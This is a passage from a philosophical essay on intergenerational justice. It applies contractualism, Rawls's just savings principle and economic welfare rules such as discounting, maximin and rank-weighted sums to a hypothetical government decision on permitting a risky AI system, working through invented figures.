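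Parfit disagrees. He imagines that people discover a way to live for a thousand years that also makes them infertile, and that everyone chooses it, so human history ends with them. He thinks this would very probably be much worse than humanity's survival, given what later people could achieve over the next million or billion years. He also thinks the choice would be wrong. On the Wide Principle, the long lives would be far less good for those who had them than humanity's survival would be for the very many people who would have followed. He adds that it would be similarly wrong to increase or ignore risks to humanity's survival.

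Parfit admits that the idea that an act cannot be wrong unless it wrongs somebody has considerable force. But he notes that Scanlon does not claim to cover all of morality, and that people given good lives have reason to be grateful for them. Avoiding complaints may matter more than earning gratitude, but he sees this as a difference of degree.

Parfit's main difficulty is that his reasoning also seems to apply to a couple who could have a happy child and decide not to. Few people think such a couple does anything bad. One could reply that the couple's other interests outweigh the lost benefit, but most people would deny that any benefit was lost. Finneron-Burns's account fits this judgement better, but it implies that, apart from the effects on people alive at the time, the end of humanity would be no worse than a decision to stop having children.

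### Small chances for many people, large claims for a few

Both sides can agree that a government should not lightly risk killing everyone alive. They disagree more about how much the living should give up to reduce that risk slightly. In a post for the think tank Rethink Priorities, the philosopher Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator argue that a contractualist donor should generally choose malaria nets over work to prevent extinction.

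In an example of Scanlon's, a technician called Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and the only way to help him is to interrupt the World Cup final for ten minutes. Contractualists think one should help him, however many people are watching, because each viewer can complain only about her own ten minutes and the viewers cannot add their complaints together.

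The post extends this to risk by judging people's claims *ex ante*, meaning by their prospects before anyone knows what will happen. In one example, Amy has a 50 per cent chance of dying within the hour, 200 other people each have a 1 per cent chance, and it is possible to remove either Amy's risk or the risk to the 200, but not both. Helping the 200 would save two lives on average, while helping Amy would save half a life. The post still concludes that Amy's claim probably wins, because it is much larger than any one of theirs. The number of people may count when the risks are similar. For example, a contractualist could help 1,000 people who each face a 49 per cent chance of death before one person who faces a 50 per cent chance.

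Work against extinction usually reduces each person's risk by very little. The post adds that any particular person not yet conceived is extremely unlikely to exist, given how many sperm and eggs their parents will produce, so they have almost no claim. According to the post, a small chance of a fate far worse than death, such as decades of torture, might give someone a stronger claim, but the chances are probably too low for this to matter much.

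In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Emma Curran reaches a similar conclusion about longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do. She argues that efforts to prevent catastrophe typically give future people only extremely weak claims to help, whether those claims are judged by people's prospects beforehand (*ex ante*) or by how people fare once the outcome is known (*ex post*). In her chapter *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, she finds contractualism largely incompatible with longtermism.

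Fischer and his co-author concede that AI could be an exception if the danger is high enough, near enough and easy enough to reduce. The Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 per cent would have reason to agree. If a safety rule cut that chance from 10 per cent to 9, everyone alive would have a chance of survival one percentage point higher. If a malaria net saved one in a thousand of the children who received one, the rule would do ten times as much for each person as the net does for each child. This case for the rule rests entirely on benefits to people alive in the next ten years.

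The argument about unconceived people seems to rule out too many claims. Any particular child who might walk through the wood in a hundred years will almost certainly never exist. If that made her claim negligible, nobody would owe it to her to bury the broken glass. A contractualist can avoid this result by considering whoever will be there, as the teacher considers next year's students. If the permit gives whoever lives in 2300 a 5 per cent chance of falling below the threshold, their claim is as strong as that of a living person facing the same chance. This approach does not help with extinction, because anyone alive in 2300 will have escaped it.

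The post is also about whom to help, whereas a government that grants the permit would be creating the danger, which is usually harder to justify. But some living people have very strong claims in favour of the permit. A patient might have a 50 per cent chance of dying this year unless the system finds a cure, which is ten times the risk to anyone in 2300. If the contractualist treats the permit like Amy's case, the patient's claim could outweigh those of future people, however many generations were exposed.

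## Rawls's just savings principle

Contractualists who compare one person's claim with another's have trouble with risks spread over many people and centuries. Rawls relies instead on the original position, which he uses mainly to decide how much each generation must save for the next. He thought the subject posed "severe if not impossible tests" for ethical theory.

Saving here means adding to what later people inherit, for example by spending money on a railway or on training doctors instead of on longer holidays. Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, explains that Rawls saw a savings principle as a schedule that fixes the share of output a society must set aside at each level of wealth. Rawls never specified the percentages.

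Rawls wanted an alternative to utilitarianism, under which a society should save whatever amount maximizes total welfare across all generations. That amount can be extreme, because there may be a great many later people and investments grow. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *The good news about just saving*, mentions a model of Arrow's in which a society should save at least two-thirds of everything it produces. Arrow thought this would put an unacceptable strain on the people doing the saving.

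### The version of 1971

In *A Theory of Justice*, the parties in the original position know that they are contemporaries but don't know when they live. If each also cares only about her own share of primary goods, they will agree to save nothing. They can't change whether earlier generations saved, and whatever they inherited, they will have more if they keep it all.

Rawls considered a meeting of everyone who will ever live, but said this would "stretch fantasy too far". Mogensen gives a clearer reason to reject the idea. The rate of saving affects who is born, so who was entitled to attend would depend on what the meeting decided.

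Rawls instead changed what the parties want by having them represent family lines and care about at least their nearest descendants. A woman who wants her children to live well will agree to save something for them.

Jane English (1977), in *Justice between generations*, objects that under this solution the duty to save no longer follows from the theory, because Rawls simply assumes that people already want to save. The assumption also doesn't settle how much they will save. One parent might go hungry to send a child to university, while another would do no more than buy a cheaper car. Some people have no children, and some children have no family to save for them.

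Family affection protects especially poorly against distant dangers. Gardiner calls policies "time bombs" when they spare the next few generations but harm distant ones. If trustworthy officials build an AI surveillance system today and a brutal government takes it over in 2200, the system might never hurt anyone the parties love.

### Why the difference principle does not apply between generations

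Rawls's *difference principle* allows inequalities of income and wealth within a single society only if they benefit the least advantaged. A surgeon may earn more than a cleaner if the higher pay attracts people into surgery and cleaners get better treatment as a result.

Benefits pass only from earlier generations to later ones, so the wealth of people in 2200 cannot help people in 2026. If each generation is richer than the one before, saving takes from the worse off and gives to the better off, and the difference principle would forbid it. Rawls could not accept this, because a society that consumed everything would leave its successors unable to maintain just institutions. He called the early savers' sense of unfairness "entirely natural" but "misplaced".

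English thought that something like the difference principle could still apply if one compared groups within generations. The better-off members of one generation could save for the worst-off members of the next, provided they had first done what they could for the poor of their own time. She expected this saving to be slow, and she accepted that a society at subsistence level might never owe its successors any progress.

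Rawls's own principle has two stages. In the first, the *accumulation stage*, a society saves to build just institutions and the wealth that supports them. It saves a small share of its output while it is poor and a larger share as saving becomes easier. In the second, the *steady state*, just institutions are "firmly established", and people no longer have a duty to add to what has been saved, but they must maintain the institutions and their material base. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls also holds that they should leave their descendants at least the equivalent of what they received.

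Rawls's just savings principle is a sufficiency view in which "enough" means enough to keep a society's institutions just. Rawls did not think this required great wealth, and he suspected that too much wealth would be a distraction. He also did not think the difference principle required endless growth. A society may turn down a policy that would make its poorest members richer if the policy would require everyone to work much harder.

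The savings principle ranks below the basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity but above the difference principle. A government therefore may not raise the incomes of today's poor by using up what later people need to keep their institutions just.

### The version that followed English

In *Political Liberalism* (1993) and *Justice as Fairness* (2001), Rawls stopped treating the parties as representatives of family lines. The parties again care only about their own shares, but they must choose a principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. English had already suggested why self-interested people might then agree to save. Rawls assumes that everyone will comply with the chosen principles, so the parties can assume that their ancestors saved at whatever rate they now choose. A higher rate requires them to save more, but it also means they inherited more.

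The role of the word "want" here is unclear. Suppose the parties first discard every savings schedule that they would not want their ancestors to have followed, and then choose selfishly from the rest. Mogensen points out that a selfish heir would most want her ancestors to have saved a great deal, so only very demanding schedules might remain after the first step. Rawls was trying to avoid that result, and he uses no such filter for principles that apply within a generation.

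Daniel Attas defends the condition in *A Transgenerational Difference Principle* (2009) by appealing to Rawls's general rule that a principle must not defeat itself when everyone follows it. Mogensen replies that a principle of saving nothing seems to pass this test, because it is reasonable for a selfish generation to follow it whatever other generations do.

The condition also faces the non-identity problem. If earlier generations had saved at a different rate, the parties would almost certainly never have been born. They might therefore want their ancestors to have done exactly what they did, however wasteful or cruel, but it would be absurd to conclude that this makes any history just. Rawls could tell the parties to assume that they would have existed anyway, but that assumption is false, and he insists that they not reason from false premises.

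### Mogensen's repair

Mogensen's solution depends on a dispute about rational choice. In *causal decision theory*, a person should choose the act she can expect to cause the best outcome. In *evidential decision theory*, she should choose the act she would be most pleased to learn she was going to choose.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor offers you a closed box and an open one containing $1,000. She has put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. A causal decision theorist takes both, because the contents of the closed box are already fixed and taking both yields $1,000 more either way. An evidential decision theorist takes only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the million.

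In Rawls's 1971 account, the parties reason causally, like people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Their ancestors have already saved or not, so they might as well save nothing themselves. Mogensen proposes that they should instead reason evidentially, treating their choice as evidence of what earlier generations saved. If everyone complies with the chosen principle, a party who picks a low rate of saving learns that she has inherited little. She therefore has to weigh what she would give up by saving more against the evidence that she has inherited more. How much she would save depends on how she deals with uncertainty, which Mogensen leaves open.

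The repair also deals with the non-identity problem. The parties already know that they exist, so they learn nothing about whether they exist by choosing one principle over another. They therefore have no reason to favour the history that produced them.

One might object that Mogensen has only replaced one convenient assumption with another. He answers that Rawls's theory seems to need evidential reasoning anyway. Rawls ignores the possibility that the parties will disagree because they are all in the same position and so will choose alike. But a party who thinks "whatever I choose, the others will choose too" is treating her choice as evidence about theirs, since her choice does not cause theirs. A causal decision theorist would need a separate estimate of what the others will do, and might need to know what happens if they fail to agree. Mogensen concedes that certain assumptions would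 let her ignore disagreement, for example that the others are equally likely to choose either of two principles, but such assumptions are hard to justify.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson raises a harder problem. Suppose the parties may choose a principle under which every generation saves nothing and leaves no descendants. If they chose it, only one generation would ever exist. Because only the first generation could have this option, the parties could infer that they are the first. They would then consume everything and let humanity end.

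Mogensen replies that the inference works only if the parties think their choice determines how many generations there are. If the choice is merely evidence of the number, they still do not know which generation is theirs. They may then prefer to learn that there are many generations, because most of these could be richer than the first and they may belong to one of them. This is a rather odd reason to reject extinction, because it depends on the parties' own chance of being rich and not on the welfare of the people who would live later.

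Mogensen's version also depends heavily on the assumption that everyone complies. Real people know that their ancestors followed no just savings principle, so a government that saves more learns nothing about what it inherited. The idea helps identify a just savings schedule, but it gives living people no selfish reason to follow one.

### Whether justice requires economic growth

Picchio asks how the parties would choose if they might belong to the first generation to save, which makes a sacrifice and gets nothing back. He compares three schedules using illustrative levels of income and wealth, where a level of 5 is enough to sustain just institutions.

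| Schedule | First generation | Second | Third | Later ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rawls's two stages | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Positive saving | 1 | 3 | 4 | More than 5 |

Maximin would favour no saving, because the worst position then gets 2 instead of 1. Picchio thinks that the parties should use *maximax*, the rule of choosing the option whose best position is best. He considers this reasonable when nobody can estimate the probabilities, there is a lot to gain, and there is no possible outcome that a person could hardly accept. Getting 1 instead of 2 in the first generation is a tolerable loss.

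Under this rule, Rawls's schedule ranks above no saving but below positive saving, which requires each generation to leave the next one richer. Picchio concludes that Rawls's method leads to a duty of continual growth, although Rawls rejected such a duty. He adds that positive saving is fairer, because under Rawls's schedule people in the steady state benefit from their ancestors' sacrifices without having to make similar ones. He also mentions the economist Benjamin Friedman, who links growth to the health of liberal institutions and stagnation to declining trust in democracy. Picchio admits that this link is controversial.

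Maximax seems to have the awkward consequence of favouring a schedule that keeps every earlier generation at 1 so that the last can be extremely rich. Picchio replies that the parties cannot imagine being the last generation, because nobody knows how many there will be. But some generation will be the last even if nobody can identify it beforehand. He allows that Rawls's theory would need "radical revision" if people knew which generation would be the last, for instance because an asteroid was approaching. People facing a serious chance of extinction from AI would not know this, but the last generation would be much harder to leave out of the parties' reasoning.

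Other philosophers set different limits on saving. Frédéric Gaspart and Axel Gosseries argue that in the steady state it is generally unjust to increase or reduce the inheritance. Attas allows a society to keep saving if this benefits the least advantaged. Steven Wall, in *Just Savings and the Difference Principle* (2003), argues that the reasoning behind Rawls's later savings principle gives Rawls reason to replace the difference principle with a less egalitarian one. Rawls himself holds that growth beyond the steady state is permissible but not owed to later people.

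### Applying the principle to the AI permit

Rawls wrote about capital, not AI, so applying his principle to the permit is an inference. The government expects the system to make people much richer in a century or two. If current institutions are already just and secure, then under his principle the government owes later people those institutions but none of the additional wealth. Making later people richer is therefore a weak reason for endangering those institutions.

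Picchio's principle gives growth more weight, but it does not justify the gamble either. His argument for maximax requires that no possible outcome be one a person could hardly accept. Extinction or permanent subjection to a small group would clearly violate this condition.

The conclusion is weaker for a society that does not yet have just institutions. A country that cannot pay for courts and schools is still in the accumulation stage, and the wealth from an AI system could help it leave that stage. The system might also protect institutions directly. If it could stop a pandemic that would otherwise bring down governments, the savings principle would count in favour of the permit as well as against it.

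Rawls's ranking of principles is also a problem. If protecting just institutions always comes before raising the incomes of the poor, even a one-in-a-billion danger to those institutions would outweigh any reduction in poverty. A government could then hardly build a power station. A workable version has to specify how small a risk must be before it can be ignored, and Rawls gives no figure.

It is also unclear whether imposing a risk counts as negative saving, which means leaving later people less than one received. A generation that burned its libraries would clearly be doing this. If it instead left them intact but with faulty wiring, and no fire ever started, one could say that its heirs had lost nothing. But the risk itself may make the libraries worth less, just as a house on a crumbling cliff is worth less than the same house inland, even while the cliff holds.

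The political theorist Catriona McKinnon supports the second view in work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. She argues that creating or hastening a means of extinction undermines human security, even if extinction never happens. Rawls's wording also supports this view, since he ends the duty to save only when just institutions are firmly established. Institutions with a one-in-ten chance of permanent collapse this century are not firmly established. A generation that creates such a danger could return its society to the accumulation stage, in which it would owe its successors better safeguards, just as earlier generations owed theirs schools.

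For Rawls, the inheritance has to be enough to sustain just institutions. A government therefore can't always make up for risk with money, as someone might by leaving an heir a large sum in cash along with the house on the cliff. Extra wealth can make up for the danger only if it makes the institutions safer or easier to rebuild, and nobody could rebuild them after an existential catastrophe.

A dangerous capability can be an asset or a debt. Rawls counted knowledge and skills as capital when they help to make just institutions possible. A cheap method of altering viruses could qualify if it led to better vaccines, but every later society would have to pay to monitor laboratories and catch anyone making weapons. The method is an asset as long as its benefits outweigh the cost of these precautions and the remaining danger. It could become a debt if a later society were too poor or disorganised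 to maintain the precautions.

In many countries, an heir can refuse an estate whose debts exceed its assets. Future people cannot refuse a widely known method or a model whose weights are already public. This is a reason to treat publishing a dangerous capability as leaving them a debt, unless there is good evidence that they will be able to manage it.

### Existential risk and the dispute about democracy

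In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons (2024) argue that Rawls's parties would care greatly about existential risk. They define an existential catastrophe, in Rawls's terms, as one that permanently destroys humanity's ability to develop a sense of justice and to form and pursue a conception of the good. They say no generation would want its predecessors to have been careless about this. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the total existential risk over the next century is about one in six. Even if that is several times too high, each generation would have reason to worry for its own sake.

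They also point out that Rawls accepted a principle that comes before even the basic liberties: people's basic needs must be met, at least as far as is necessary for them to understand and use their rights. An existential catastrophe would defeat that principle as well as the others. But the same principle could also support the claim of the patient who will die this year without a cure from the AI system. His claim may concern a basic need, and if so, it would not rank below the savings principle the way a claim to higher income does.

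Extinction complicates the test of what people would want earlier generations to have done. Anyone who asks the question lives in a world where humanity survived every risk that ended before she was born. She might be glad that her ancestors took those risks, since she inherited the benefits. On Mogensen's version, where the parties are certain that they exist, news that their ancestors took large risks could even be welcome. The test works better for dangers that are still active, such as a weapon that earlier people invented and nobody can get rid of, and for lasting damage, because the people who suffer it exist and can object.

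Another difficulty is that Rawls lets the parties use only general facts that are well established and not controversial. Porter and Gibbons think that nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics qualify, but they list AI with the wrong values as still disputed. The UN panel's warning of June 2026 makes AI harder to exclude. But experts still disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, so the parties might know that the danger exists without having an agreed estimate of its probability.

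Porter and Gibbons then draw a more contested conclusion, that the parties have some reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice. They doubt that democracy always minimises existential risk. Voters have little incentive to learn about complicated dangers or correct their mistakes, because one vote rarely matters. Politicians seeking re-election prefer policies that help people soon and leave the costs for later. The parties could instead let societies try systems that protect the other liberal rights but give up equal voting, for example by giving informed citizens more influence or choosing legislators by lot. Porter and Gibbons do not claim that their reason for not requiring democracy is decisive or that they know which system would work best.

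A defender of Rawls could say that citizens of a just society would be wiser than real voters. Porter and Gibbons reply that Rawls himself expects people to remain biased and poorly informed. Another objection is that people could not be expected to accept having less political power than others. Porter and Gibbons answer that this arrangement would protect interests more fundamental than an equal vote, including survival. Rawls could also leave the problem to the people who write the constitution, who might give courts or large majorities special powers. Porter and Gibbons doubt that this would be enough, because most democracies do almost nothing about existential risk even though their constitutions vary a good deal.

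Some theorists think large groups of voters can judge better than a few experts. The best-known argument assumes each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, which Porter and Gibbons doubt is true for existential risk. They are more hopeful about some reforms, particularly legislative chambers of randomly selected citizens who can question experts and deliberate at length. But they suspect such a chamber might do even better if it screened out the least informed candidates.

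Their case against requiring democracy is much weaker than their case that the parties would care about existential risk. It needs only the possibility that some untried system would do better, and one could imagine a similar possibility for suspending almost any liberty. They accept that other requirements of Rawls's theory might have to be dropped too. They concede that today's democracies outperform today's non-democracies, though they think liberal institutions may explain this more than elections do. They also leave aside Rawls's main argument for political equality, that citizens need it for their self-respect.

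Experiments with voting rights are also hard to evaluate and to run safely. Nobody can compare political systems by waiting to see which ones prevent extinction, so Porter and Gibbons would have to judge them by how they handle smaller long-term problems. If an experiment goes badly, people who have lost the vote cannot vote to end it. The experiment could end in lock-in, and permanent oppression of all humanity is an existential catastrophe by Porter and Gibbons's own definition. A randomly selected chamber alongside an elected parliament is a safer experiment, because voters could still abolish it.

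## Principles for sharing welfare between generations, compared on one example

Rawls's savings principle requires a society to preserve just institutions. It gives little help when one generation could give something up so that others would gain far more. Economists have proposed several rules for such choices, and these rules are easiest to compare when applied to the same figures.

### Three options for three generations

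Suppose the government deciding on the AI permit has three options. It can refuse the permit and keep things as they are (Hold), pay for safety research and phase the technology in (Steady), or grant the permit at once (Fast). The choice affects three generations of equal size, each made up of people born within a 30-year span. The spans begin about 120 years apart, so the generations' lives do not overlap. The table gives the welfare of a typical member of each generation under each option.

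| Option | First generation | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Steady | 48 | 60 | 70 | 178 |
| Fast, if it goes well (probability 0.8) | 55 | 90 | 100 | 245 |
| Fast, if it goes badly (probability 0.2) | 55 | 10 | 10 | 75 |

A life at 50 is comfortable by present standards, a life at 10 is hard but still worth living, and a life at 0 is no better for the person than no life at all. The figures are invented. We assume that welfare can be measured precisely enough to say that a rise from 50 to 60 is as large as a rise from 60 to 70, and that the same number of people live under each option, though not the same people.

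Under Steady, the first generation gives up 2 and later generations gain 10 and 20. Under Fast, the first generation gains 5 whatever happens, and only later generations face the danger.

### Adding up welfare

Utilitarians favour the option with the largest total, or the largest expected total if the outcome is uncertain. Fast has an expected total of (0.8 × 245) + (0.2 × 75) = 211, against 178 for Steady and 150 for Hold, so a utilitarian would grant the permit at once. She would still do so if the chance of the bad outcome, p, were anywhere below about 39 per cent, because Fast's expected total, 245 − 170p, would exceed Steady's 178.

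A utilitarian counts the losses of the second and third generations in full. But she does not also object that the first generation took the gamble and the losses fell on other people.

Adding up welfare can also require the extreme saving that Rawls wanted to avoid. In *Theories of intergenerational justice*, Gosseries (2008) compares capital to a bag of seeds, which multiply if people sow them instead of eating them.

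How much a society should save depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number, η. If one person consumes twice as much as another, an extra dollar does 2^η times as much good for the poorer one. In the simplest growth model, where output is proportional to capital, a society that gives all generations equal weight should save a share 1/η of its output. That share is two thirds if η is 1.5, as in the Arrow model that Mogensen discusses, and half if η is 2. *Justifying Social Discounting* (Zuber and Asheim, 2010) reports that James Mirrlees similarly calculated in 1967 that present generations should save up to 50 per cent of their net income.

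Gosseries worries that if nobody knows how many generations will follow, every generation might have to save and none would enjoy the result. This worry is overstated for the simple model, where consumption rises from each generation to the next. But the people who give up most of their output are the poorest who will ever live, and Arrow and Rawls objected to this.

### Discounting later welfare

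The usual way to reduce the burden of saving is to discount later welfare by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. In the same model, if capital earns a return r and society discounts welfare at a rate δ, the best share to save is (1 − δ/r)/η. With a 5 per cent return and η at 1.5, a discount rate of 1.5 per cent lowers the share from 67 per cent to 47 per cent, and a rate of 4 per cent lowers it to 13 per cent.

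Discounting welfare means counting a toothache in 2250 as less bad than an equally painful one today. Ramsey, who founded this branch of economics, refused to do this, calling it "ethically indefensible" and blaming it on a weak imagination. The economists Arthur Pigou and Roy Harrod agreed, and so did Rawls, although he saw that discounting would correct some of utilitarianism's harsher results. Gosseries points out that a person may reasonably prefer a pleasure sooner rather than later in her own life, but that the same preference becomes a moral problem when the later pleasure belongs to someone else.

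Ramsey's objection does not apply to discounting money, because an extra $100 will do people in 2150 less good if they are much richer than people today. Discounting it for that reason does not require caring less about them. Economists usually discount future consumption at a rate of about δ + ηg, where g is the growth rate of consumption, and only δ discounts people for being born late. Zuber and Asheim compare two well-known sets of figures from the debate on climate change. Nicholas Stern argued for a δ of 0.1 per cent a year and an η of 1, while William Nordhaus proposed 1.5 per cent and 2. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, Stern's discount rate is 2.1 per cent and Nordhaus's is 5.5 per cent. A $100 loss in a century's time is worth about $12 today at Stern's rate and 41 cents at Nordhaus's.

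The numbers in the example already measure welfare, so only δ applies to them. Discounting makes a government less cautious, because it shrinks Fast's possible losses as well as its large possible gains, while the first generation's certain gain of 5 keeps its full weight. Without discounting, the utilitarian accepts up to a 39 per cent chance of the bad outcome before she prefers Steady. At Stern's δ, she accepts about 40 per cent, and at Nordhaus's about 81 per cent. At 4 per cent a year, the rate in Acemoglu and Lensman's model of AI adoption, the second generation counts for less than a hundredth as much as the first, and Fast would rank above Steady even if the bad outcome were certain.

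The chance that later people will not exist is a better reason for discounting. If humanity has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying out each year, it has about an 11 per cent chance of doing so before the second generation is born. A planner who builds a sea wall for that generation should therefore count the wall's benefits at 89 per cent of their full value. This treats people equally, since someone who never exists cannot benefit. But it supports only a low discount rate. Ord's estimate of a one-in-six existential risk over the next century corresponds to about 0.18 per cent a year, and it includes catastrophes that leave people alive, whose welfare should count in full.

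This kind of discounting also does not suit decisions that change the chance of extinction. If the permit makes extinction more likely, a government that only raised its discount rate would give future people less weight because the permit endangers them. It should instead count extinction among the permit's possible outcomes, with its own probability.

### Maximin between generations

Under maximin, the government chooses the option with the highest minimum welfare across all generations and possible outcomes. That minimum is 50 under Hold, 48 under Steady and 10 under Fast, so the government chooses Hold. (If it compared each generation's expected welfare instead, it would choose Fast, whose lowest figure would be 55.) Steady loses because it leaves the first generation 2 worse off, and it would still lose if later generations gained a thousand times as much. A welfare floor above 10 and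 no higher than 48 would permit both Hold and Steady, but would permit Fast only with a risk limit of at least 20 per cent.

As Rawls saw, a rule like maximin forbids a poor first generation from saving, because later people cannot repay it. HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice* explains that the "just" rate of saving under maximin is therefore zero when there is no population growth or technical progress.

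Robert Solow worked out in 1974 that the best path under maximin keeps consumption constant forever, as Hold does. He found that this is possible even if production needs a finite resource such as oil, provided that people can replace the oil with machines easily enough. But that constant level depends on what the first generation starts with, so if our ancestors had followed maximin from the Stone Age, people would still be living as they did then.

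Arrow in 1973 and Partha Dasgupta in 1974 studied a version of maximin in which parents care about their children, as Rawls had proposed. Suga and Udagawa, in *Characterization of the Maximin Choice Function in a Simple Dynamic Economy*, report that Arrow's consumption path has a saw-tooth shape. The first generation saves, because its own welfare rises when its children do well. The second generation is then better off, so maximin gives it no reason to pass the gain on, and it spends the extra capital and leaves the third generation where the first began. Dasgupta showed that such a plan is time-inconsistent, meaning that people who reconsidered it later would not want to carry it out. The second generation also cares about its children, so it would save if it applied maximin afresh to what it had inherited.

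Edmund Phelps and John Riley showed in 1978 that saving need not be zero if generations overlap, because people can save when young and receive part of the return from their successors in old age. This helps with pensions, but the second generation in the example cannot repay the first.

In *Are generational savings unjust?* (2007), Gaspart and Gosseries accept that saving is in principle unjust once a society has just institutions. Gosseries explains that the victims are the worst-off members of the saving generation. Suppose the first generation's average of 50 includes some people at 20. If the government can spare enough to pay for Steady, Gosseries would have it help those people first, because the second generation may never include anyone as badly off.

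Gosseries makes an exception for foreseeable misfortune. If people today knew that earthquakes would strike the next generation but spare their own, they would have to save enough to keep the next generation from being worse off than they are. The same reasoning would apply to a foreseeable pandemic. Uncertainty can also strengthen the case for saving. In *Optimal Maximin Accumulation with Uncertain Future Technology*, Calvo (1977) extended maximin to an economy whose future technology is risky and proved that maximin then requires at least as much saving as under certainty.

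Maximin forbids the first generation to save for later generations' luxuries, but it can require the first generation to give up welfare for their safety. Suppose Hold is less safe than it looks, and old technology might fail and leave the third generation at 40. The worst possible position is then the third generation's 40. If the first generation could raise it to 45 by giving up 2, maximin would require the sacrifice.

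### Giving more weight to worse-off generations

Zuber and Asheim propose a compromise in which weights depend on how well off a generation is, and not on when it lives. One first puts the generations in order from worst off to best off. The worst-off generation counts in full, the next counts for a fraction β, the one after that for β², and so on. For three generations, the value of an option is

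W = u(x₁) + β·u(x₂) + β²·u(x₃),

where x₁ is the lowest welfare, x₃ is the highest, β is between 0 and 1, and u is a function that can give further priority to gains at the bottom.

Suppose β is 0.8 and u leaves the welfare figures unchanged. Hold is then worth 50 + (0.8 × 50) + (0.64 × 50) = 122. Steady is worth 48 + (0.8 × 60) + (0.64 × 70) = 140.8, so Steady ranks higher. Hold would rank higher only if β fell below about 0.15, which would give the worst-off generation more than six times as much weight as the next worst-off.

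Because Steady's figures rise over time, ordinary discounting with the same β would also give it 140.8. The two methods differ when later people are worse off. If Fast goes badly, ordinary discounting gives the first generation full weight and values the outcome at 55 + 8 + 6.4 = 69.4. The rank-based rule puts the two ruined generations first and values the outcome at 10 + 8 + 35.2 = 53.2. A government using the rank-based rule could not make the bad outcome look better by arguing that it was far in the future.

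Zuber and Asheim's conclusion about climate policy applies equally well to other long-term dangers. If later people will be richer despite climate change, someone who strongly dislikes inequality should discount their consumption heavily and favor Nordhaus's gradual approach. If climate change will make later people poorer, the same person should discount at a negative rate and act even more strongly than Stern recommended.

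The rule also avoids two extremes that Asheim and Zuber (2014) describe in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*. Suppose everyone is at the same level, and the first generation can make a sacrifice that gives every later generation a small, equal benefit. Utilitarianism always requires the sacrifice if there are enough later generations, while maximin never does. With β at 0.8, the first generation should give up at most about four times what each later generation gains, however many generations there are. The rule approaches a simple sum as β approaches 1, and leximin as β approaches 0. Leximin refines maximin by breaking ties using the second-worst positions, then the third-worst, and so on.

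The choice of β is therefore hard to avoid and hard to justify. The same β also has a very different effect if one ranks individuals instead of generations. With β at 0.8, the hundredth-worst-off person would count for less than a billionth as much as the worst-off, so in a world of billions the rule would be almost the same as maximin. Asheim and Zuber prove a general version of this: if one copies a population enough times, the rule ranks outcomes as leximin would. A real compromise among individuals requires a β extremely close to 1.

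Asheim and Zuber acknowledge that the rule still lacks a good treatment of uncertainty, which is a serious gap for decisions about AI. One simple approach is to average the values of the outcomes, weighted by probability. This gives Fast a value of (0.8 × 191) + (0.2 × 53.2) = 163.4, ahead of Steady. But the result depends on u. Suppose u is the natural logarithm, so that a rise from 10 to 20 counts as much as a rise from 50 to 100. Steady is then worth 9.87, Fast 9.79 and Hold 9.55. Two people who use the rank-based rule and agree on β and every probability could therefore still disagree about whether to grant the permit if they choose different functions for u.

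### When the future is very large

The three generations in the example may be far too few. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) defines strong longtermism as the view that what matters most about today's most important decisions is their effect on the long-term future. People can reach this view from several moral theories, most simply by adding up everyone's welfare without discounting and assuming that a very large number of people are still to come.

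If a thousand more generations follow, each with the same welfare as the third, the totals become 50,150 for Hold, 70,178 for Steady and an expected 82,211 for Fast. The first generation's welfare is now less than 0.1 per cent of the total, so it hardly affects the ranking.

Fast still comes first, even though longtermists are known for worrying about existential catastrophe, and a thousand ruined generations would be one. But they would look for a fourth option, such as delaying the permit for one generation. If the delay reduced the chance of ruin from 20 per cent to 19, the reduction would be worth about 900, and the delay would lose perhaps 50. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded from similar reasoning that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of everything else.

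Forethought's essay argues against that conclusion while accepting that the long term matters most. It describes a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero but make all future civilisation 5 per cent less valuable by locking in authoritarian control. The expected value of the future is 99 per cent of its potential without the government and 95 per cent with it. Someone who cared only about avoiding catastrophe would choose the world government and leave later people worse off on average.

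The main objection to longtermism in this form is that tiny probabilities can justify enormous sacrifices. With a thousand extra generations, reducing the first generation from 50 to 0 would be worth it for a one-in-1,800 improvement in the chance that Fast goes well. With a billion extra generations, an improvement of one in 1.8 billion would be enough. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably, so living people could make sacrifices based on a guess.

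One response is to put an upper limit on how valuable the future can be. The essay describes a guaranteed future in which a hundred billion people at any time are free and wonderfully happy. Few people would exchange it for a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better. Simply adding up welfare would favour the exchange if the better future contained more than a thousand times as much of it. If value has an upper limit, and the happy future is already close to it, the exchange is bad. But a limit is also unfair in one respect. Once the total is close to it, another million people's happiness or misery hardly counts, merely because so many others have already lived well.

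When the number of people can vary, adding up welfare also ranks a large enough population with lives barely worth living above a smaller one with excellent lives. This result worried Parfit, who named it the Repugnant Conclusion. Asheim and Zuber avoid it by extending their rule to populations of different sizes, so that extra lives at a given level of welfare contribute only a limited total, however many are added. If β is 0.8 and every life worth living adds some value, any number of lives at a welfare of 1 is worth at most 5 in total, while Hold's three generations at 50 are worth 122.

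## Who the worst-off group is

Maximin and the rank-based rule of Zuber and Asheim both depend on who counts as the worst-off. The example of Hold, Steady and Fast has so far treated each generation as a single group. But a government could also look for the worst-off among social classes or individuals, and this may change which option it should choose.

### Rawls's definition

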